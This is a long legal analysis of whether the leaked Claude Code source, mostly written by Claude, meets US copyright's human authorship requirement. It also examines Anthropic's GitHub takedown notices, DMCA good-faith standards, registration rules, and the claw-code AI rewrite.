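Edward Lee, a law professor who runs ChatGPT Is Eating the World, filed a brief supporting Allen. Lee's paper *Vibe Coding Authorship*, dated 27 March 2026, four days before the leak, criticizes the Office more broadly. According to the abstract that beSpacific reproduces, the Office's restrictive view has caused a "copyright contraction". Lee argues that as businesses and individuals describe code to a model instead of typing it, fewer programs qualify for copyright and the copyright in the rest covers less. Lee sees the same happening to text, pictures and films.

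If the Office is right, copyright will cover less, but that does not show that the Office has misread the Act. It may be a reason for Congress to change the law, which is essentially how the D.C. Circuit answered Thaler's similar complaint. Lee's objection to the report's treatment of editing is harder to dismiss. Lee argued on the blog that selecting, editing and adapting cannot be separated from iterative prompting. In the report's Midjourney example, the user marks part of a meadow scene and replaces the word "trail" in the prompt with "stream". The Office says that such editing can count towards authorship, but typing the same word into a new prompt for the whole picture does not.

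The Office can defend the distinction, because a user who marks one area keeps the rest of the picture and decides where the change goes. But the difference depends on what the system preserves between steps, not on whether the user gives instructions in words. Lee's view that prompting and editing form one creative process is much more convincing when the system carries earlier decisions forward.

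Allen's main argument is a comparison with cameras. Photographers get copyright even when much of the picture is due to luck, so he says the Office holds AI users to a double standard. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes an example from the Office's own practice manual that helps his argument. Ten members of a photography club photograph the Washington Monument on the same afternoon, and the Office registers all ten pictures, though some are remarkably similar. None of the photographers designed the monument, and each may have thought about the picture for only a few seconds.

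The Office answers that photographers do not own everything in their pictures either. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a photographer had taken a picture of a father carrying his daughter piggyback near a church. The court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church. A photographer owns what comes from decisions such as where to stand and how to frame the scene, which directly fix features of the picture. A short prompt does not fix features directly, as the twelve owl pitchers show.

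A long prompt may still determine some of the output. Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, points out that copyright can protect an original combination of ideas, and that someone can infringe the copyright in a story by taking its detailed plot, characters and setting without copying a sentence. Sookman argues that if a prompt sets out a plot that fully and the model follows it, the user should have a thin copyright in those elements of the output. The Office's reply that Midjourney always fills gaps defeats a claim to the whole image, which is what Allen made. It is weaker against someone who claims only what the prompt specified, and the Office already accepts that human expression can remain in AI output when the person supplies a drawing.

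Allen also argues that a person can become the author of an unplanned result by adopting it. He relies on *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings. The court remarked that if an engraver's bad eyesight, or the shock of a clap of thunder, accidentally produced a variation, the engraver could adopt it and copyright it. The Office replies that the engraver's own hand made the slip. Under the court's remark, which was not necessary to the decision, people can claim their own accidents but not expression that came from somewhere else.

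For the same reason, an art collector who rejects several drafts and accepts the next is not the painter. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a designer a thumbnail sketch and approved the finished floor plan, and the court held that the builder was not the plan's author. Allen conceded in his brief that picking a shell on the beach may not make someone the owner of that shell. His choice among some 2,500 images may show excellent taste, but it added nothing to the image he chose. Kashtanova's choices for *Zarya of the Dawn*, by contrast, created a new sequence of pictures and text.

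## Whether Claude Code meets the human authorship requirement

No court has ruled on Anthropic's copyright in Claude Code. Evren, who writes the newsletter Legal Layer, notes that no court has yet applied the human authorship requirement to code from any AI coding tool. A judge would have to apply rules made for photographs, maps and comic books to a program, and the result would probably differ between parts of the program.

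### The argument against Anthropic

Anthropic's critics can put their case in four steps:

1. Copyright protects only expression that a human originated.
2. A person who prompts a model does not originate the expression in its output.
3. Claude wrote the source code of Claude Code from prompts.
4. Therefore, no copyright protects the source code.

The human authorship requirement is the hardest of these to attack. Anthropic's best objection would be that *Thaler* concerned a picture and binds few courts, whereas Congress gave copyright to programs partly because companies invest in them, which they still do when a model writes the code. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning was about who can be an author, and the Copyright Act uses the word "author" for both programs and pictures. *Feist* also rules out investment as a substitute for authorship. Even Edward Lee, who wants vibe-coded programs to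 have copyright, does not ask courts to recognise a machine as the author. Lee argues that the people directing the model are authors, and Anthropic would almost certainly argue the same.

The main legal dispute is therefore about prompting. The Copyright Office drew its conclusion mostly from image generators, and a coding agent is much easier to control than Midjourney was in 2022. If an engineer tells it to move the retry logic into a separate function with a particular name, it usually does exactly that. *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (Jahner, 2026) quotes Marsha Gentner, a copyright lawyer who compares programmers making such choices to photographers, who get copyright "even though the camera does the actual work".

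But control over a program is often not control over its expression. When an engineer makes a request more precise, most of the added detail concerns what the program must do, such as retry three times, double the wait each time, and give up after a minute. Section 102(b) leaves these functional requirements free for anyone to use. The woman in *S.O.S. v. Payday* gave human programmers this kind of information, and it did not make her an author. Vorys' *Vibe Coding*, a law firm article, reaches the same result for vibe coding, in which people mainly contribute "unprotectable ideas and high-level directives". That is right about ordinary requests but too broad as a rule about every prompt, because a prompt can contain expression of its own, some of which may reappear in the output.

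Claude wrote most of the program, but probably not all of it. Critics can reply that a company suing for infringement must prove that it owns a valid copyright, and that Anthropic has the version history. Those are good reasons to make Anthropic identify the passages that humans wrote, but they do not show that humans wrote none.

Even if each premise is roughly true, the conclusion does not follow, because it would require that Claude wrote all of the code and that people contributed only prompts. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), copyright protects a human author's original expression even if the work also includes AI-generated material. If Claude wrote 95% of a program, copyright can still cover the remaining 5%, and perhaps the way a person arranged the whole. The argument is therefore much stronger against particular passages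 than against the program as a whole.

### The layers of the code base

Any surviving code that people typed themselves has the same copyright protection as code in an ordinary program, excluding the parts dictated by function. Even if only 2% of the 512,000 lines qualify, that is more than 10,000 lines, and someone who posts the complete leaked source copies all of them. Anthropic therefore does not need a copyright in every file to have a claim against a complete copy, but it does need to show that the human-written part is original and more than trivial.

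Copyright protects human edits to Claude's output if they are creative. Changing a timeout from 30 seconds to 60 or correcting a misspelled variable is not creative, but dividing a tangled function into clearer pieces and explaining them in new comments could be. Michael Justus, a lawyer, notes in Bloomberg Law's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (2026) that the Copyright Office has also mentioned tools that let a person highlight a passage of AI-generated text and accept or reject suggestions line by line. But an engineer who asks Claude to make the edit is prompting again, and Lee and the Office disagree about how much prompting counts toward authorship. Cherny said he made no edits by hand, so his part of the program may contain almost no human edits to protect.

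The source of a coding agent also contains a good deal of ordinary English, including tool descriptions, help texts, comments and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the program sends to the model along with the user's request. If a person wrote this prose, it may be Anthropic's clearest example of human expression, because a paragraph on handling ambiguous requests can take far more forms than a routine that compares two numbers. Justus includes prompts among the human-written materials that copyright may protect even when agents write the code.

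Short instructions are harder to protect, however. There are only a few natural ways to tell a model not to delete files without asking, so a copyright in one of them would come close to a copyright in the rule itself. It is also unclear whether engineers or Claude wrote the prose, since Cherny said, in a remark repeated by beSpacific, that Anthropic uses Claude "for literally everything".

AI-written code that engineers accepted unchanged is probably the largest part of Claude Code, and under the Copyright Office's approach it has no copyright. Anyone could copy a file of this code word for word, sell it or put it in a competing product. Evren describes such code as in the public domain "in everything but name".

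### What a copyright in the arrangement would cover

The remaining possible basis for human authorship is the selection and arrangement of the whole program. The Copyright Act protects compilations, which are works made by choosing and ordering existing material in an original way, even if nobody owns the material. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Have businesses, AI engineers stopped boasting* (2026) presents this as a better way to analyse vibe-coded programs than the Copyright Office's rule on prompts. Lee's *Vibe Coding Authorship* would count a person as an author if they structured a program's modules, its architecture or the displays that users see in an original way.

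Lee accepts that this copyright would be thin and would stop only nearly identical copies, because the author contributed only the arrangement of the pieces. If people arranged Claude Code but did not write its modules, a competitor could use the module that draws the terminal screen word for word, but someone who posted all 1,906 files in their original folders would infringe. The copyright could be quite useful against the copies that appeared on GitHub, but nearly useless against a competitor who borrows parts or a developer who reorganises the program while rewriting it.

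To claim copyright in the code's arrangement, Anthropic would have to show that a human arranged it. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) quotes the Copyright Office's test from the 1960s, which lists selection and arrangement among the elements of authorship that a machine might have "conceived and executed". If Claude decided how to divide a feature into files, that division is no more human-authored than the lines Claude wrote in them. Human arrangement is harder to prove for recent code because, by Anthropic's own account, people increasingly supply the goal and leave the method to Claude.

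The arrangement must also be expression, because copyright does not cover methods. An engineer who says "we designed the architecture" may have decided that the agent should ask permission before it runs a risky command, or that its memory should work through an index. Those are methods. If the engineer instead divided the permission code into eleven files, named them, and grouped certain checks together to make the code easier to read, that is closer to expression, although programmers often make such choices for speed or because their tools require them.

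*Panel 5*, Rebecca Tushnet's notes on an April 2026 Berkeley symposium, records law professor Pamela Samuelson's account of how courts narrowed copyright protection for software. *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986) protected software, including program structure, very broadly. Six years later the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, responded by starting from *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 decision that a book explaining a bookkeeping method gives no monopoly on the method. The tension between protecting software and excluding methods remains in the statute. *What Is Copyrightable in Software?* (Duan, 2026) calls copyright law "internally inconsistent" because it protects code but also has exclusions that conflict with that protection.

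Justus thinks a copyright in arrangement could be valuable where "the secret sauce is the architecture rather than the code". This is too hopeful for most software. An architecture is usually valuable because of how it works, which a competitor is free to copy. The copyright would cover only the arrangement, which the competitor has least reason to want.

### Five code changes

Five hypothetical changes to a coding agent illustrate when code might meet the human authorship requirement. In each, the employer would own any copyright in the engineer's contribution.

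Suppose an engineer types "add a timeout to shell commands", Claude writes 180 lines in three files, the tests pass, and the engineer merges the change without reading it. Under current law, copyright almost certainly covers none of this code. The request is only an idea, and the Copyright Office rejects what it calls "authorship by adoption", which The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* compares to claiming copyright in a work that one finds. Reading the code before merging it would not change the result, because approval adds no expression. Even a win for Allen, who entered 624 prompts, would not obviously help someone who entered one.

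Another engineer spends two days on a six-page specification for the permission system. It lists the kinds of risky command, explains what happens when the user refuses, and gives the exact wording of twelve messages. Claude then writes 900 lines of code that follow it. The specification is almost certainly protected by copyright. But someone who copies the 900 lines copies only the twelve messages from the specification, and those are probably protectable if they are more than stock phrases.

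The rest of the 900 lines probably has no copyright. The engineer could use Sookman's argument that a sufficiently detailed combination of ideas is expression, and claim a thin copyright in whatever the specification determined. But that argument was about plots and characters, and this specification mostly determined the code's behaviour. This prediction is less certain than the one for the timeout, because no court has considered a case where a model closely followed a specification this detailed.

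A third engineer writes 60 lines of pseudocode, an outline of a program in a mixture of English and code. The engineer names the functions, puts the steps in order and explains them in comments. Claude turns the outline into 140 lines of working TypeScript that keep the names, comments and grouping. This resembles *Rose Enigma*, the drawing that remained visible in an AI-generated picture. According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), the Office would protect the engineer's surviving expression with a scope like that of a derivative work, but not the AI-generated elements standing alone. A competitor could therefore reuse the syntax and error checks that Claude added, but not the engineer's comments.

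It is fairly certain that something here is protectable, but much less certain how much. Pseudocode describes steps, and a court will not protect any steps that the task requires. The engineer's best case for owning Claude's wording may be one where the outline was so complete that Claude only had to convert it into TypeScript. The engineer could then rely on *Andrien*, the case about the printer who combined maps. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, a person can be the author of what someone else produces if the process is "rote or mechanical transcription".

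In the fourth change, Claude writes 300 lines, and the engineer deletes 100 of them, rewrites 80 by hand, and leaves 120 as they were. Copyright covers the 80 rewritten lines if they contain creative choices, but not the 120 unchanged lines. This is the safest claim of the five because the engineer wrote the new wording directly. The Office's examiner accepted that Allen's Photoshop changes added the same kind of authorship. If the 80 lines differ from Claude's only in formatting and variable names, there may be nothing to protect.

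Finally, an engineer might ask Claude for four versions of each of six modules, pick one of each and decide how to connect them. The number of possible combinations, 4,096, is little evidence of human authorship. If the engineer always picked the fastest version, the selection followed a rule and involved no creative judgment. If the engineer considered how the pieces would fit together and devised an unusual structure for them, the combination might have a thin copyright, but the individual modules would have none. Justus warns that choosing two or three outputs, or arranging standard components in an obvious way, may not be enough. The legal principle is well established, but it is quite uncertain how a court would apply it to generated modules.

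The number of hours or prompts is therefore a poor guide to authorship. The engineer who rewrote 80 lines in an afternoon has a better claim to the resulting code than the one who spent two days on a specification. Evren thinks a developer is probably the author of modules they "substantially redirected", but that is too generous if the developer only told Claude to meet different requirements. Evren also suggests, correctly, that prompt logs and design documents may have their own copyright, but that copyright does not extend to the code they led to.

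### Whether more capable agents give people more control

A better agent can give its user more control over expression because it follows detailed instructions more faithfully and fills fewer gaps itself. The Office left this possibility open, as Copyright Alliance points out. In *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, Sidley expects cases about joint works to help determine when prompts give a user enough control. Courts in those cases consider whether each person contributed expression, so an engineer who dictates wording or structure would have a stronger claim than one who describes a result.

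A better agent needs fewer instructions. An early model might have required an engineer to explain each function and then correct or rewrite some of them. A later model can produce the same feature from a one-sentence prompt. The user could still specify every detail but has less reason to, and copyright depends on what a person actually contributed.

Human involvement in writing code at Anthropic has decreased. In June 2026 Cherny described running loops, which are programs that prompt Claude and determine what to do next. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Is Anthropic's Boris Cherny just abandoning copyright for computer programs of Anthropic?* (2026) quotes Cherny as saying, "My job is to write the loops". Lee comments in the post that this removes even the human prompt. If Cherny writes a loop by hand, the loop may be copyrightable, but the code it generates is a step further from anything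 Cherny wrote. The post also quotes an Anthropic employee who says Claude completed a task over one or two days "with pretty minimal help from me".

Those remarks came after the leak, so they are poor evidence about version 2.1.88. They suggest, however, that Anthropic's claim to later versions is weaker, unless engineers have started to contribute more in some other way. In *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, Lemley (2024) predicted that creativity would increasingly lie in asking the right questions, which strains the distinction between ideas and expression. A person may be essential to a program because they knew what to ask for, yet have written nothing that copyright covers.

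### How much protection the software industry would lose

Several law firms already advise clients that vibe-coded software has no copyright. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes*, written in response to the Anthropic leak, states that source code "largely" vibe-coded or created by an AI system is not protectable expression. It cites *Thaler*, but that ruling is narrower because Thaler had disclaimed any human contribution. Venable adds that human selection, arrangement, editing or refinement may still qualify for protection. This brings its position close to that of Avery Williams, a lawyer who told Jahner that using AI is not "some sort of scarlet letter" that makes everything it touches ineligible. Susan Goldsmith, another lawyer in the same article, was more pessimistic about whether directing an AI can amount to authorship, saying that "so far the answer seems to be no."

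Mark Lemley of Stanford makes the broadest claim, in a new article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Lemley on the End of Software Copyright* (2026). He argues that AI-generated code is uncopyrightable in each of three cases. If the tool reproduces someone else's proprietary code, the user can lose protection even for original parts mixed in with it. If it reproduces open-source code, the licence can oblige the user to open the resulting program to copying. If it generates new code, that code has no human author.

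The argument is strong for new code, the case that matters most for Claude Code. The open-source case is different, because a developer who has to publish a program under an open licence still owns a copyright in their own contribution, since such licences work through copyright. The three cases also leave out programs like the hand-edited example above, which contain both a person's own writing and the model's.

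Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, considers the consequences of denying copyright to AI-generated code. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has put his company's share at about 80%. Microsoft's chief executive put its share at 20% to 30% in early 2025. If none of this code has copyright, Guadamuz writes, one of the world's most profitable industries is now in the public domain, although licences, company valuations and mergers all depend on software copyright. Guadamuz offers two options, accepting that result or adapting the law, and then suggests a third possibility, that the tools to accommodate AI-generated code may already exist.

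The scale of the problem is a good reason to doubt that the question is settled, but the figures overstate the immediate loss because most of them, like Anthropic's, count only new code. If a company with 10 million human-written lines adds a million in a year, has AI write 75% of them and deletes nothing, AI has written 750,000 of its 11 million lines, or about 7%. That share will grow every year, and it will grow much faster in a young program like Claude Code, whose team constantly replaces its code. But most large software companies still have a lot of human-written code to rely on.

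Companies may also depend on copyright less than they once did. At the Berkeley symposium, the former Microsoft lawyer Jule Sigall said that copyright mattered a great deal to executives in the 1980s, when companies sold copies of programs much as publishers sell books. It mattered less once companies sold subscriptions to software on their own servers, because a pirated copy was then of little use. Sigall rated the importance of copyright as low by the 2010s and suggested that it might be none in the AI era. Another participant, Cathy Gellis, asked whether these businesses would work without copyright in the background, and Sigall acknowledged that it might still affect what companies do, according to the notes in *Panel 5*.

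Claude Code fits Sigall's description fairly well, because the harness does little without a model and Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls. A competitor could connect a copy of the harness to a different model, so Anthropic would still lose something, but it would keep control of its models, which are the main thing it sells.

Open-source developers could lose more. Their licences let anyone use the code on certain conditions, which are binding only if the code is copyrighted. Asay argues in *Artificial Code* that as more code falls into the public domain, these licences will become less effective and companies will turn to secrecy and patents. Less software would then be open for others to study and build on.

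However, a harmful consequence does not make someone an author, and a court could leave the matter to Congress. The Copyright Office also thinks existing law is adequate, but it means that purely AI-generated material should stay unprotected. Guadamuz's suggestion is more persuasive if it means that courts can protect human contributions under the rules on editing and arrangement. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are already preparing for that by documenting what their engineers contribute and keeping people involved in high-value projects. Existing law offers much less protection to a company whose engineers only state a goal and approve the result.

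Lee proposes filling that gap with a separate right for AI-coded programs, which would last three years if the owner registers the program and one year otherwise. Samuelson told the symposium that she had favoured a special right for programs in an earlier, similar debate about software, but now thinks she was wrong because courts adapted copyright to software well. Those courts, however, could assume that a programmer had written the code, and were deciding which parts of the programmer's work to protect.

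## Takedown notices and lawsuits when authorship is in doubt

Anthropic had the leaked code removed from thousands of GitHub pages within about a day, without showing that a human had written any of it. A takedown notice requires much less of a copyright owner than a lawsuit does. The size of the difference depends on what the sender must declare and what happens if the declaration is wrong.

### One notice and 8,100 repositories

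On 31 March 2026, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice that named the repository nirholas/claude-code and 96 of its forks, which are copies in other users' accounts. GitHub disabled the entire network of about 8,100 linked repositories, of which Anthropic had individually named just over 1%.

GitHub usually leaves forks online unless the takedown notice explicitly includes them, a policy it announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014). Its current guide makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. GitHub may disable such a network entirely if the sender declares that they have reviewed a representative number of forks and believe that all or most of them infringe as much as the original. Anthropic made that claim, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Anthropic's lawyer also stated that the entire repository infringed, so under the guide the users did not get the one business day that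 GitHub otherwise allows for removing particular files.

Some of the disabled repositories contained nothing from the leak. Anthropic has a public repository for Claude Code, and GitHub's terms let any user fork a public repository. The developer Daniel San's fork contained only skills (reusable instructions for the agent), examples and documentation. Another developer, known as Theo, had only edited a skill. The most likely explanation is that GitHub's records linked the repository with the leaked code to Anthropic's public one, which put lawful forks of the public repository in the same network. If so, Anthropic's lawyer could have checked dozens of forks of the leaked code, found the leaked files in all of them, and still been wrong about the network as a whole.

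Anthropic partially retracted the notice on 1 April, limiting it to the one repository and 96 forks, according to a PCMag report excerpted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Cherny said the wider removals were "not intentional". Thariq Shihipar, also of Anthropic, blamed "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

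GitHub disabled 8,100 repositories, but many accounts state that Anthropic sent 8,100 notices, including Jenkins and heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, which repeats the figure from Jenkins. The headline of GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code* is similarly wrong, although the article itself describes a single request. Jenkins also reports that GitHub processed 2,661 takedown notices in 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories, so 8,100 notices would have been three times the previous year's total from all senders.

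Anthropic made one sweeping statement about a network of 8,100 repositories that it had apparently misunderstood. This matters to the question of good faith because, if it had sent a separate notice for each repository, someone would have had a chance each time to notice that a fork contained only documentation.

### The notices of March 2025

Anthropic had made the same statement about forks a year earlier, after people extracted code from an early Claude Code package. In its first notice from March 2025, Anthropic reported the repository dnakov/claude-code and listed about 190 forks (GitHub, 2025). GitHub disabled a network of 438 repositories. Anthropic had therefore named more than 40% of the network, so it had a much better basis for a statement about the rest than it did in 2026.

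The second notice, also published by GitHub (2025), concerned a project called OpenAGI. Its developer had taken the extracted TypeScript and removed the login requirement, and said so in the project's introduction, which Anthropic quoted in its notice. GitHub disabled 15 repositories, a few more than Anthropic had listed, because users were still making forks when the notice arrived.

The 2025 notices also had a firmer basis in authorship, because people had probably written most of the early code in those repositories. GitHub's 2025 form had questions about ownership, open-source licences, access controls and forks, but none about whether an AI had written the work. GitHub did check the notices, since both were revisions that it had asked Anthropic to make.

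### What the sender swears to

Under section 512(c)(3) of the Copyright Act, the sender of a takedown notice must state a good-faith belief that neither the copyright owner, its agent nor the law has authorized the use. The sender must also state that the information in the notice is accurate and swear that they have authority to act for the owner of an exclusive right.

The statute applies the penalty of perjury only to the claim of authority, but on GitHub's form the sender swears in a single sentence both that the information is accurate and that they have authority. According to the guide, the oath also covers the statement about forks. On that wording, Anthropic's representative swore to a claim about the fork network that turned out to be wrong.

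That still falls well short of perjury, which requires a person to state something they do not believe. A company's web form also probably cannot extend the crime to a statement that Congress did not require anyone to swear to.

The sender of a takedown notice does not have to give a registration number or say who wrote the work. Authorship still matters indirectly, because the sender must state that they are authorized to act for the owner of an exclusive right. If a repository contained only code without a human author, no such right would exist and the statement would be wrong, even if the company that sent the notice had paid for the code.

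A user can raise this in a counter-notice by swearing to a good-faith belief that the host removed the material through "mistake or misidentification". GitHub's guide gives the example of a takedown notice from someone who does not hold the copyright. GitHub forwards the counter-notice to the sender of the takedown notice. Under section 512(g), GitHub must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless that sender notifies GitHub that it has sued the user to stop the alleged infringement.

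Someone who posted the complete leaked source would take a risk by claiming in a counter-notice that the code has no human author, since some of it probably does. A user who posted a single file, and had good evidence that Claude wrote all of it, would be in a much better position. Even that user's counter-notice would have to include their name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, which many hobbyists would be reluctant to do over a file they did not write.

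### Whether a notice for AI-written code is in bad faith

Section 512(f) makes a person liable if they "knowingly materially misrepresent" that material is infringing. Anyone injured when the host relies on the false statement can recover damages, including legal costs. The same rule applies to a user who lies in a counter-notice.

O'Reilly asks whether a company can send a takedown notice for code that copyright may not protect. The accusation of bad faith is that Anthropic must have known its notice was false, because its staff said that Claude wrote nearly all of the code and, on this view, AI-written code has no copyright.

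*Lenz v. Universal Music*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2015 and amended in 2016, is the leading case on what the sender of a takedown notice must know. Universal had YouTube remove Stephanie Lenz's 29-second video of her small children dancing in the kitchen while a Prince song played in the background. The court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, because the law authorizes fair use. The test is subjective, so a court cannot hold an owner liable for honestly concluding, after considering the question, that a use is not fair, even if the court would have concluded otherwise.

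The accusation would be hard to sustain against Anthropic under this standard. The company would need to have known that the material did not infringe, but the law on how much human input authorship requires is unsettled, as Tech Policy Press notes. Anthropic could honestly believe that its engineers became authors by directing Claude, as Edward Lee argues. Even if it accepted the Copyright Office's view of prompts, it could believe, probably correctly, that a complete copy included some code or prose that people had written.

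A better argument is that the notice was too broad. Anthropic declared that the entire repository infringed, which was an overstatement if most files had no human author. The overstatement could be material, because if Anthropic had listed only the files that people wrote, GitHub's procedure would have given the user a business day to delete those and keep the rest online. But a court would still need evidence that Anthropic knew which files lacked protection and claimed them anyway.

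*Lenz* concerned fair use, and no court has said that the sender of a takedown notice must also consider whether the work has a human author, though that would be a natural extension. GitHub already tells owners to confirm that they own the copyright in an original work before they send a notice. A company that deliberately avoids the question might still be liable, since the Ninth Circuit accepted that wilful blindness can count as knowledge. Wilful blindness requires believing that the damaging fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Public boasts about AI-written code do not meet that test, but a company would very likely meet it if an internal memo concluded that a particular module had no copyright and the company then sent a notice to someone who had copied only that module.

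Senders of takedown notices are occasionally held liable. In *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004), a maker of voting machines had used notices against people who posted its leaked internal emails. A federal court in California held the company liable because no reasonable owner could have believed that copyright barred people from posting the emails about possible faults in the machines. Anthropic also used copyright to contain a leak, but the Diebold emails were evidence in a public debate about elections, while most of the GitHub copies reproduced a commercial program. The court also asked what a reasonable owner would have believed, but later that year the Ninth Circuit adopted its subjective test, which is more forgiving to senders.

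The owners of the lawful forks have a separate complaint that does not depend on who wrote Claude Code. According to PiunikaWeb, the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the removals DMCA abuse and said that it is not legal to send a notice "for something that breaks no copyright". Orosz was right that the notice should not have reached those forks, but a false notice creates liability under section 512(f) only if the sender knew it was false. The quick retraction suggests that Anthropic did not know, and it also limited the damages anyone could claim. Anthropic would find it harder to say it did not know a second time, because it has now learned that a network can include forks of its own public repository.

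Takedown notices work against hosts like GitHub that want to keep their legal protection, but some copies of the leaked code went to decentralized platforms, which wshoffner.dev says do not respond to notices. The Innovation Attorney argues that the available legal tools are suited to a single wrongdoer, not near-instant worldwide copying. Anthropic could sue an individual who refused to remove a copy, but it would then have to address the authorship question directly.

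### Registration before a lawsuit

Section 411(a) requires registration before a lawsuit. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court unanimously held that applying for registration is not enough. A news organization had sued a website that cancelled its licence but kept the organization's articles online. The organization had applied to register the articles, but the Copyright Office had not yet acted on the application.

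This could leave Anthropic short of time after a counter-notice. It would have at most 14 business days to sue before GitHub restored the material, while an ordinary application can take months. When a lawsuit is pending or expected, the Copyright Office offers special handling for an extra fee and aims to examine those applications within five working days. That might be fast enough for a routine claim, but an application for a largely AI-written program is more likely to prompt questions from the examiner.

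If the Copyright Office refused registration, Anthropic could still sue after notifying the head of the Office. The head could then join the case to argue that the work cannot be registered, and might well do so. Anthropic could claim all of Claude Code, accept a refusal, and ask a judge to decide whether prompting is authorship, but this would be a slow and public way to remove a copy from GitHub.

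The safer course is to claim only the human contribution. Copyright Office guidance from March 2023 requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim, because it has no human author. An application for version 2.1.88 might claim "computer program text written by employees, and selection and arrangement of AI-generated code", and exclude the AI-generated code. In a lawsuit, the defendant would immediately ask which lines the claim covered, and Anthropic would need the version history and session logs to answer.

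The examiner would see little of the program. For a long program, the Copyright Office normally requires only the first and last 25 pages of source code, and the applicant may black out trade secrets. At 50 lines to a page, those 50 pages would contain 2,500 lines, or about 0.5% of the leaked code. Registration would therefore show that the Office accepted Anthropic's description of its claim, but would be little evidence of who wrote the other 99.5%.

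### Errors in the application and the value of a certificate

If Anthropic registered the program without mentioning Claude, a defendant could challenge the certificate under section 411(b). The defendant would have to show that Anthropic included information it knew was inaccurate, and that the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. The court must ask the Office whether it would have refused.

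The Supreme Court interpreted the knowledge requirement generously in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric designer, had registered 31 designs in one application. The rules allowed this only for works published together, and Unicolors had initially reserved some of the designs for particular customers. The Court held that an applicant who misunderstands the law lacks the necessary knowledge, just like one who gets a fact wrong. But the Court said judges need not believe every claim of ignorance. They can consider how significant the error was, how complex the rule is and how much experience the applicant has with copyright.

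*Unicolors* would protect Anthropic if it made an honest mistake about a borderline case, such as whether an engineer's detailed outline made the resulting function human-authored. It would help much less if Anthropic left Claude out of the copyright application altogether, because the disclosure rule had been public for three years when the code leaked, Anthropic has specialist copyright lawyers, and the head of the product had said publicly that Claude was writing the code.

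Under section 410(c), if the owner registers within five years of first publication, the court must presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts in the registration certificate are true. The defendant then has to produce evidence to the contrary. For version 2.1.88, the five years end in March 2031. The presumption would cover only what Anthropic had claimed. If Anthropic had excluded AI-generated code, the presumption would not apply to that code, and Cherny's statements would be good initial evidence for a defendant arguing that the exclusion covered most of the program.

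The timing of registration also determines what Anthropic could recover. Statutory damages usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Section 412 rules out statutory damages and attorney's fees for infringement that began after publication but before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of first publication. That period ended around 30 June 2026 for material first published in version 2.1.88, but it probably started sooner for code that had appeared in earlier releases, even in compact form. Registration takes effect on the day the Office receives a complete application, so a slow examination does not delay it.

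If Anthropic missed the deadline, it could still seek an injunction, its actual losses and the infringer's profits. A hobbyist who posted the code for free would have no profits, and Anthropic would struggle to show how many subscriptions it lost because of one copy among thousands. Suing that person would cost far more than Anthropic could recover. A competitor that sold a product containing the code would be a more plausible defendant, especially if it began copying after Anthropic registered.

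As of early December 2026, there was no public report that Anthropic had registered Claude Code, sued anyone for copying the leaked source, or received a counter-notice over it. A registration could most easily have gone unreported, because companies rarely announce applications. A counter-notice would be harder to miss, because GitHub publishes those it processes. So far, no dispute between Anthropic and the people who copied its code has required a court to decide who wrote it.

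## Whether an AI rewrite of leaked code infringes

Anthropic's takedown notices covered copies of the leaked TypeScript. They did not remove claw-code, the AI rewrite that became more popular than any of those copies. The notice of 31 March named another repository and its forks, and there is no public sign that Anthropic ever asked GitHub to remove claw-code. Gregg and Koustenis therefore probably go too far when they describe claw-code as "different enough to survive a copyright takedown".

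### The history of claw-code

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer who was among the heaviest users of Claude Code, described the rewrite on the project's page, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (2026), credited to his GitHub account, instructkr. He woke at 4 a.m. on 31 March to many messages about the leak. His girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action against him just for having the code on his computer, so he "ported the core features to Python from scratch" and published the result before sunrise.

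Jin directed the work through oh-my-codex, a tool by the developer Yeachan Heo. It runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in repeated loops and has several agents review the code in parallel. Jin called the result a clean-room rewrite that copied no proprietary source. But he also said the session began with "reading the original harness structure", which seems inconsistent with the usual meaning of a clean room.

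The repository apparently held the leaked code itself at first. Jin wrote that he studied it, thought about the legal and ethical questions, and decided he did not want the "exposed snapshot" to remain the main source tree. Posting that snapshot carried the same legal risk as posting any other copy of the leak, regardless of whether the Python code that replaced it infringes.

The early Python version was also much smaller than many accounts suggest. Jin's page describes an incomplete port with fewer working parts than the original. Several of its files mainly listed the original's commands and tools or summarized progress on the port. The port also included a "parity audit", which checked the Python code against a local archive of the leaked code. By contrast, Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, writes that the developer translated the entire codebase,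 and Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* describes the project the same way.

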